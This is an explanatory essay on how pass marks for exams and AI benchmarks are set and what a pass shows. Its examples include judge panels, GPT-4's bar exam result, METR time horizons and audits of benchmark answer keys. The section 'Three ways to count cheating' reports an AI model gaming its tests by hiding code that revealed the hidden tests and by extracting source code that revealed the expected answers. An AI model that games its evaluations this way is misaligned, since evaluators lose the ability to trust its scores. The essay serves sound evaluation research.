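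A pass under this method supports the claim that a model scored like people whose supervisors consider them competent, and the organizers can attach error rates to that claim. This is the only method described here whose pass mark depends on how candidates perform outside the test, which makes it attractive for certifying models. But it is hard to carry out, because someone would first have to establish which of several dozen models keep books well, and an organization that knew this might not need the test.

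### Human baselines and the designer's own choice

Designers of AI benchmarks often compare models with a human baseline, the score of a named group of people on the same items. If they use the group's average as a pass mark, a pass means that the model scored at least as high as that group's average on those items. The average of a qualified group is an odd minimum, because roughly half of the group will fall below it even if all of them are good enough to practise. If the group is instead made up of paid volunteers who don't know the subject or don't care about the result, a model can beat the baseline without being much good.

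Finally, the designers may pick a number, as AI developers do when they write thresholds into their own safety policies. If they give no reason, a pass shows only that the model reached the target they chose. A round number such as 85% may still be sensible, but the designers' choice alone doesn't justify it.

### Is every pass mark arbitrary?

In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the American education researcher Gene Glass argued that every method then used to set pass marks either produces an arbitrary number or derives one from arbitrary premises. Skill in reading or arithmetic increases gradually, and there is no point at which a pupil changes from incompetent to competent. Judges who estimate what a "minimally competent" person would do are describing an imaginary person and have no way to check the description. Yet the resulting number can decide whether a pupil gets a diploma. Glass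 preferred to ask whether performance had risen or fallen, because that doesn't require a pass mark.

James Popham, a leading advocate of criterion-referenced testing, replied in the same journal that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or based on someone's judgement. Pass marks are based on judgement, but they needn't be capricious. Similarly, no law of physics requires the speed limit outside a school to be 30 miles an hour rather than 28, but there are good reasons, such as braking distances, for choosing 30 over 70.

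Later specialists have conceded Glass's premise. Zieky and Perie, for example, deny that a "true" cut score exists. Cizek and colleagues write that judges create the pass and fail categories by translating a policy into a point on the scale, and that this work is seldom purely statistical or impartial. They answer Glass that somebody has to decide who may practise medicine, with or without a test, and that it is better to decide by a deliberate procedure that others can examine. Zieky and Perie advise organizers to document a panel's work as if someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every step.

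This reply seems right, but it supports a range of pass marks better than any single one. Good reasons could rule out 40 and 95 for the bookkeeping test and still leave everything from 65 to 75 open. A candidate who scores 90 would pass at any mark in that range, but whether a 72 passes may depend on who was on the panel and what the organizers told them. Cizek and colleagues note that organizers who want to raise expectations to "world-class" levels may open the session with a talk about how undemanding the old standards were, which urges the judges to set a high pass mark.

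Panels usually set pass marks using a written description of what people at each level can do. A vague description tells outsiders little about what a pass means. If the description lists specific skills, some candidates will pass on their total score without having all of them, and others will fail despite having some of them. A certificate that gives a model's total score and then lists what it can do has the same problem.

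### How far judges disagree

Researchers can measure the size of the open range. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) compares ten lecturers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates with five language models. Both groups set a pass mark for the same 120-question multiple-choice exam, which 73 second-year students had taken.

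The lecturers had taught the curriculum for at least two years. They attended two hours of training and practised on five questions. They were told that a borderline student studies an average amount and knows just enough to pass. They also saw the students' past grades, a "reality check" meant to bring their estimates closer together. Each lecturer then rated all 120 questions without group discussion, with the correct answers in front of them.

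The lecturers were colleagues who taught the same course and had received the same training, but their individual pass marks ranged from 59.23% to 81.21%, with an average of 69.13%. The students' mean score was 74.6%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 15% of the students would have failed under the most lenient lecturer's pass mark and about two-thirds under the strictest lecturer's.

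Averaging removes much of this difference. Kassab puts the standard error of the panel's pass mark at 2.33 points, so another ten lecturers from the same pool could plausibly have set it anywhere from about 64.5% to 73.7%. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from differences in how strict the judges are overall, so adding judges would reduce it, but adding questions would hardly help. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges.

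The judges also disagreed about which questions were hard. About 65% of the variance in the lecturers' estimates came from individual judges' views of particular questions and random noise, while only 18% came from differences between questions that the judges agreed on. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.437 with the share of students who answered each question correctly, which is modest for a method that depends on predicting students' results. This check is imperfect because the judges had to predict how borderline students would do, and the comparison uses the whole class.

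### Language models as setters of pass marks

The five models in Kassab's study came from the GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude families. Each received the same material as the lecturers, including a slide presentation about the method, and was prompted to act as a faculty expert. Their pass marks ranged only from 66.18% to 72.15% and averaged 68.94%, almost the same as the lecturers'. The standard error was 1.28 points, although there were half as many models as lecturers. The models' estimates also correlated slightly better than the lecturers' with the questions' actual difficulty, at 0.552.

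Kassab deducted a margin for chance errors in the students' scores, which gave final pass marks of 64.67% for the lecturers and 64.48% for the models. The same 52 of the 73 students passed under either mark. Both marks require 78 correct answers on the 120-question exam, so no student could have passed under one and failed under the other. The identical results therefore add no evidence beyond the closeness of the two marks.

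The closeness of the two averages is more interesting, but the lecturers and the models had seen the same past grades, which may have pulled both groups towards the same answer. Each model also ran only once. The five models may have agreed with one another because their developers trained them on similar text, in which case they don't amount to five independent opinions. When asked to explain their reasoning, they gave quite different accounts. DeepSeek identified borderline students from their grades, while MedGemma didn't describe a student at all and lowered its estimates as the questions got harder. Models can therefore agree on their estimates without all of them judging how a borderline student would do, which is the task that gives the pass mark its meaning.

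Kassab concludes that language models could assist judges but shouldn't set high-stakes standards on their own. Even a model that predicted borderline students' performance perfectly would be competent but have no mandate to decide how good a future doctor must be. Its independence would also be doubtful if the candidate were another model from the same developer.

The study also used a norm-referenced method, which places the pass mark 60% of the way from the score expected by guessing to the score of the student at the 95th percentile. This reportedly gave a higher mark, 68.20%, and only 47 passes, but the comparison looks unreliable. With four options per question, guessing yields 25%, so the formula could give no more than 70% even if the student at the 95th percentile had a perfect score. According to the paper, all three marks include the deduction for chance errors, about 4.5 points,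 which would lower that maximum to 65.5%. The 68.20% is therefore probably the mark before the deduction. Subtracting the 4.5 points would bring it to about 63.7%, below the other two marks.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The dispute that followed illustrates the difference between passing an exam and ranking high among the people who took it.

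The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US jurisdictions use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer practical writing tasks. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues ran the simulation and reported a score of 297 in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023). Martínez gives the score as 298 in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half.

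Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark for this exam. The most common was 270, but Missouri and Minnesota accepted 260, New York required 266 and Arizona 273. A graduate who scored 265 could qualify in Minnesota but not in New York. GPT-4 scored above all of these marks. The jurisdictions had set them for people who also had to finish law school and pass a character review, so the model's result shows only that it scored above the marks these states set for law graduates.

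The claim about the top 10% had much weaker support. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report cited no source for the claim. Martínez found that it probably came from a footnote in an early draft of Katz and colleagues' paper. The footnote mentioned a percentile chart available online. The best-known charts came from Illinois, and on the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

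Most candidates who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates had taken the exam before. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, compared with about 282 for a July sitting. Martínez therefore recalculated how GPT-4 ranked against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
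|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published charts, but the last two are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a normal distribution. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the examiners scale the written half to match, so he took the mean total to be 287.6. He worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and its pass rate for first-time candidates, using

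σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the pass mark's distance from the mean in standard deviations, which follows from the share of candidates who fail.

On these assumptions, 62 of every 100 first-time candidates scored below GPT-4, and 31 scored below 270. Of the 69 who passed, 31 scored below GPT-4, putting it at the 45th percentile of that group. (The paper's abstract says 48th, which its tables give for a score of 300.) The same performance therefore ranks near the top of one group and slightly below the middle of another. Even the 45th percentile may mean less than it seems to, because lawyers gain nothing professionally from scoring well above the pass mark, as Martínez points out.

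Martínez also questioned the score itself. When he repeated the multiple-choice half, the model got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 75.7% originally. It got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. On the exam's scale these are about 150 and 164, which correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time candidates on that half.

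He objected that the essay grading departed from official practice in three ways. Official graders have a detailed guide for each question, but Katz and colleagues reported no rubric and compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland. The Maryland examiners say these are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, so it isn't clear what score a matching essay deserves. The graders were lawyers from the research team with no reported training in marking bar exams, whereas official graders begin by blindly marking the same 30 essays until their scores agree. The team's graders also knew at first that they were marking a model's work.

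Katz and colleagues had partly answered this in their paper. They gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose scores were equal to or higher than the ones they had given themselves. They accepted that judgements of essays vary, but argued that because the answers were published and multiple reviewers had scored them, any error was unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed.

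The numbers support them on that point, and Martínez largely agrees. With 158 from the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 needed 112 on the written half to reach 270. By his estimates, only 3% to 5% of first-time candidates score that badly, so GPT-4 would have failed only if the graders had mistaken terrible essays for ordinary ones. Its percentile rank is far more sensitive to grading errors. If the true score for the written half was 131 rather than 140, GPT-4 falls from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half, and below the 5th among those who passed. The uncertainty in grading was therefore enough to undermine the norm-referenced claim about GPT-4's rank, which made the headlines, but not the criterion-referenced claim that it passed.

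### A cutoff chosen by designers: EverydayBench

With other benchmarks, the ranking is robust even though the pass itself is fragile. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. An LLM judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. The agent passes a task if no part scores below 3 and the weighted average is at least 4.25, or 85% of the maximum, which the designers describe as better than "good".

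They then tested how much that choice matters by recalculating the results of 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and agent software, using cutoffs from 75% to 95%. The rank correlation in the last column compares the order of the 19 combinations at each cutoff with their order at 85%. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

| Cutoff | Passes, all runs | Passes, Claude Opus 5.5 | Rank correlation |
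|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 1.000 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 0.868 |

A journalist could truthfully report that Claude Opus 5.5 satisfactorily completes 86%, 55% or 12% of everyday tasks, depending on the definition of "satisfactorily". The ranking of the systems changes much less. Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 always ranks first, sometimes in a tie. The ranking becomes noticeably less stable only at a pass mark of 95%, where so few runs pass that two combinations score zero.

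Without the rule that no part may score below 3, only five more runs would have passed, because a result that averages 4.25 rarely contains a part that bad. Having a cutoff at all does change some rankings. GPT-6 Sol with the Qwen Code software ranks seventeenth by average score but eighth by pass rate, because a pass rate treats a near miss the same as any other failure.

Huang and colleagues show users how much the choice of 85% matters, which few benchmark designers do, but their test can't establish whether 85% is right. To find out, someone would have to ask the people who requested the trip plans at what score they would have used a plan without redoing it, which would amount to a contrasting-groups study.

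### A line taken from physicians: ClinConsensus

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its pass mark on physicians' own scores, to give it a clinical basis. The benchmark has 2,500 open-ended medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. Physicians answered 285 randomly chosen cases, and a separate group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the pass mark is 10.

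Zheng and colleagues say that this method follows contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods, but they had no contrasting group of poor answers and did not identify borderline physicians. The pass mark is a human baseline, with the usual drawback that many of the humans miss it. The median physician's answer met 9 criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers fall below the pass mark.

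The benchmark's main score isn't a pass rate. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets nothing, and credit then rises in equal steps. If s is the number of criteria met, the credit is

max(0, s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 10 of the 30 criteria scores 4.8%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The eleven models tested averaged between 17.8% and 32.9% on this score, although they met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria. Zheng and colleagues treat the gap of about 20 points as a sign that many answers meet scattered criteria without reaching the physicians' level.

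The formula would produce a gap of about that size even if every answer cleared the line. An answer that meets 15 criteria is well above the line but scores 50% by one measure and 28.6% by the other. If all of GPT-5.2's answers had cleared the line and still met an average of 52.1% of the criteria, its score would have been about 31.6%, slightly below its actual 32.9%. The gap therefore doesn't show how many answers fell short.

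All eleven models met more criteria on average than the physicians, who met 34%, even though the designers had removed cases on which earlier models met more than half of the criteria. Physicians marked the physicians' answers, while GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, marked the models'. On a separate set of model answers to 250 cases, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% as met. A pass mark set with one grader therefore means something different when another grader applies it. The criteria also aren't weighted by clinical importance, so an answer could meet 20 of them and still omit the one needed to save the patient.

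Zheng and colleagues also tried nearby pass marks, from 6 to 16 criteria. With each one, the rank correlation with the original order stayed at 0.96 or above, and the same three models came top. Ranking the models by the average share of criteria met, which needs no pass mark, gives exactly the original order, so the physicians' answers made no difference to the ranking.

The choice of pass mark greatly affects whether a given answer passes. Zheng and colleagues don't list pass rates for different marks, but they count 2,608 answers, 9.5% of the 27,500, that met 8 or 9 criteria. All of these would pass if the mark moved from 10 to 8. The researchers call the benchmark a diagnostic tool rather than a pass/fail certificate, and describe the mark of 10 as an anchor taken from physicians' answers, not a universal threshold for clinical safety.

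## What a pass shows about reliability

Even if everyone agreed that 70 was the right pass mark, the bookkeeping model might have scored 72 by luck. If its true rate (its generalized accuracy) were only 68%, it would still score 70 or more on about 37% of 100-item tests, because some sets of questions happen to suit it. A model with a true rate of 72% should pass, but it would fail about 29% of these tests.

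| True rate | Chance of passing, 100 items | Chance of passing, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 68% | 37% | 9% |
| 72% | 71% | 93% |
| 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Most mistakes therefore involve models close to the pass mark. If half of the candidate models have a true rate of 68% and half have 72%, about a third of those that pass a 100-item test have a true rate below the pass mark. With 1,000 items, the share falls to about 9%. These figures assume that the items are a random sample and that the grader is never wrong.

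### Requiring a margin

One remedy is to pass a model only if the whole confidence interval for its score meets the pass mark. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, applies this rule to failure rates. The evaluator sets the highest tolerable rate before the test, and the claim that the system stays within it counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound on the measured rate is no higher. Otherwise the claim stays unresolved, which Srivastava warns does not mean the system is safe. Nobody has validated the method as a whole, but this part of it is ordinary statistics.

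On the bookkeeping test, a pass mark of 70% means tolerating a 30% failure rate. With a one-sided 95% bound, a model would need 78 correct answers out of 100 to pass, or 725 out of 1,000. A model whose true rate is 70% or lower then has less than a 5% chance of passing. But models that are only slightly better than they need to be would often fail too. One with a true rate of 72% would pass about 11% of the time with 100 items and 38% with 1,000. To have a four-in-five chance of passing the 100-item test, a model would need a true rate of about 81%.

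For jobs that require very few mistakes, the main difficulty is the number of trials needed. A model with failure rate f passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below f, an evaluator needs enough trials without a failure to bring that probability down to 5%, which is roughly 3/f trials. The middle column below gives Srivastava's figures, and the last column gives the number of trials needed if the model fails once.

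| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

To be 95% confident that a model gets at least 99.9% of invoices right, a firm would have to check 2,995 of them and find no mistakes. Even a model that gets 0.05% of invoices wrong, half the tolerable rate, would have only about a 22% chance of passing.

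The arithmetic also requires independent trials under the conditions in which the firm will use the model. Running 100 items thirty times each doesn't provide 3,000 independent trials, because a model that gets an item wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allow for this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by modeling an AI agent's repeated runs of the same task as correlated.

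### An average or several pass marks

A high total score can hide a serious weakness in one area. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents succeeded in 79% of jobs monitoring the training of models, but in only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models.

A conjunctive rule, which sets a pass mark for each area, would catch such a weakness. Srivastava goes further and refuses to calculate any overall score, so a good accuracy result cannot make up for missing evidence that staff can stop the system when it goes wrong.

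But each additional pass mark gives a good model another chance to fail by bad luck. Suppose the bookkeeping test has five sections of 20 items each, and a model has a true rate of 75% in every section. The model has about a 90% chance of scoring 70 on the whole test. Its chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 is about 79% in any given section, but only 30% in all five. With 100 items per section, the chance of reaching 70% in all five would rise to 58%. When sections are short, failing a test that requires a pass in every section is therefore weak evidence that the model has a weak area.

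### One success or all of them

A similar choice arises when a model makes several attempts at the same task. If its chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success in all k attempts) = pᵏ

AI researchers often use pass@k for the chance that a model passes at least one of k attempts at a task, and pass^k for the chance that it passes all of them. If the model has a 72% chance of passing each of five independent attempts, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 19%. A developer could report either figure as the share of tasks that the model "solves".

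The higher figure, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, is the useful one when someone can easily recognize a successful attempt. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs doesn't mind four bad proofs if the fifth is valid. A firm that runs its payroll every month without checking the result needs the lower figure, the chance that every attempt succeeds. A developer who can retake a test also needs only one success in several attempts to pass. If the developer tests a model on three fresh sets of 100 bookkeeping items and publishes the best score, a model with a true success rate of 68% has a 75% chance of reaching 70, compared with 37% for a single try.

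The formula for passing all k attempts also applies to a job with k steps that must all go right. Closing a month's accounts, for example, might take ten steps.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs a mistake. If the model noticed every failed step and retried it once, its reliability per step would rise from 80% to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten steps would rise to 66%. Noticing its own mistakes can therefore matter as much to an agent's reliability as avoiding them, and a test made up of single questions doesn't measure how well it notices them.

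### What METR's time horizons assert

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete includes a success rate in its definition. METR, a research non-profit, introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long people typically take. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

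METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, report that METR lacked a valid time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. METR then fits a curve for each model:

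ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means p falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8.

A model's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

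The shape of METR's curve is open to doubt. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for models as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, whereas METR assumes a steady increase in difficulty. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range. If a model's success rate barely changes there, a small error in measuring it can move the 80% horizon a long way.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects higher success rates to show the same trend. If the two horizons grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds and horizons double every four months, models will reach any given task length at 80% about ten months after they reach it at 50%.

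A success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks could mean that the model can reliably do half of them, or that it has a 50% chance on each. METR's answer is "somewhere in between". On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, at least one of the six runs would succeed on 98% of the tasks, and all six would succeed on 2%. With the pattern METR describes, at least one run would succeed on about 67% of the tasks, and all six on about 33%. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help on only about a third of the tasks.

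### Later figures and real work

By 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

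That headline leaves out the success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, the model fails half of its attempts at such tasks. The new figure may also differ from earlier ones partly because the tasks changed. When METR (2026) adopted its previous task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, each model's estimate shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier confidence interval.

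OpenAI's figures for its own research work are much lower. Its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. On that evidence, the task length at which they succeed half the time is a few hours at most. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research, and that at 80% success the gap widened between June and October. OpenAI cautions that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates would understate the progress.

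Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different work. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real jobs, though its newest results include some less clean tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A firm that wants to know how often a model will succeed on the firm's own work should give more weight to records like OpenAI's, even though they are less tidy than a benchmark.

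### Three ways to count cheating

A time horizon also depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

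METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the highest figure as nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a certificate required a horizon of more than 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail if cheating counted as failure and pass if it counted as success. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the model would pass on the estimate of 71 hours but fail if the whole interval had to exceed 40 hours.

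Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who wants the work done within the rules. But it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model satisfies the scoring program, whether or not it did the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the estimate depends heavily on extending the curve from other tasks. This helps to explain why the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

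METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Counting cheating as failure makes a model look weaker, so it is the less cautious choice when the conclusion is that the model lacks a capability.

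### Why a fail can show more than a pass

Failing a test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, even when passing would be only weak evidence that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices, who are undergraduates in science or engineering, score 60%. The evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, and that a score of 60% or more would be minor evidence for it and would call for further testing.

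They reason that answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model with the expertise to help with it should beat the novices easily, so a model that can't do so almost certainly lacks that expertise. But a model without the expertise might still beat them, for example by recognizing the most plausible option.

Bayes' theorem shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose that 99% of models with the capability would reach 60%, along with 60% of models without it, and that before the test the evaluators think the chance that this model has it is 50%. If it reaches 60%, the probability rises to

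0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) ≈ 62%

If it falls short, the probability drops to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40) ≈ 2%

On a very hard test, by contrast, a pass would be strong evidence of the capability and a fail would mean little. The bookkeeping exam is more like the easy test, because it supplies all the figures a model would have to find in an office. Failing it is a good reason to reject a model, but if the model passes, there is reason to test it on real ledgers.

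A low score can rule out a capability only if the model performed as well as it could. McCaslin and colleagues note that model reports often leave it unclear whether a low score reflects a lack of capability, poor prompting or safeguards that made the model refuse. If 30% of capable models would score below 60% for reasons like these, a low score in the example would reduce the probability that the model is capable only from 50% to 43%. Because scores also vary by chance, a model would have to score 51 or less on a 100-item test before the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 60%.

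Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often need to know whether a model can succeed at least once, because a criminal can discard failed attempts. If a model fails at a harmful task 299 times in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate per attempt is below 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5%, evaluators would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row.

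## What gives benchmark designers authority, and where it fails

All of these calculations assume that the answer key is correct. People accept a key because they trust whoever wrote it, and that trust has to rest on the writer's competence, mandate or independence.

### What a designer decides

A designer chooses the items, the key, the harness and the human baseline, and usually says what the score means.

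Choosing test items mostly takes competence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks, explains its rules for choosing them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark of that name. The items are small puzzle games without instructions. The designers banned letters, numbers and recognizable pictures, such as keys, so that general knowledge wouldn't help. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also had a player make up to a million random moves, to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

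Writing the answer key also takes competence, and outsiders can overrule the designer when the key is wrong. A football association can decide what counts as offside because its rules define the term. The designers of a bookkeeping exam can likewise decide whether candidates must round to the nearest penny, but they cannot decide what a column of figures adds up to. A candidate who finds a mistake in the key is right, however eminent the designers are.

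A benchmark's designer has the authority to impose one harness so that results are comparable, even though no single harness is the correct one. An exam board may ban calculators for the same reason. But a harness, like a calculator ban, can hurt some candidates more than others, so it matters whether the designer has a stake in who does well.

Whether a model outperforms humans on a benchmark can depend on the choice of human baseline. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a contest in which teams of people attempted a small, unrepresentative set of problems from the institute's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team (19%) but fewer than the teams combined (35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved). Mathematical expertise isn't enough to decide which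 of these figures is "the human score". Epoch published both, so readers can choose.

Designers often announce what a score means before any model has taken the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents its 2,500 questions by subject experts as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. That claim is partly a forecast, and writing hard questions doesn't give designers special authority to make it.

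### Audits of the answer key

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real open-source software. The model gets the report and the code, and its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden software tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of the problems each reviewed by three engineers and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

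OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. In one case, programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

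The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which o3, a strong model, kept failing. Tests that reject good fixes would be more common among those problems than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full 500 would be 16.4%. Tests too lax to catch a bad fix would mostly be among the problems that o3 passed, and to find them, someone such as a project's maintainers has to read the passing code.

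Models can also pass faulty tests by remembering the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later release of the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

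OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

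Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the deeper review, so the true share could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of these may have had lax tests, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Adding 30 points to a model's score to correct for broken tasks would therefore be wrong.

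In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June. Together these make up 42% of all 350 original problems, though an error in a problem doesn't necessarily change its answer. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If the original answers to all 19 were wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62% on those 50.

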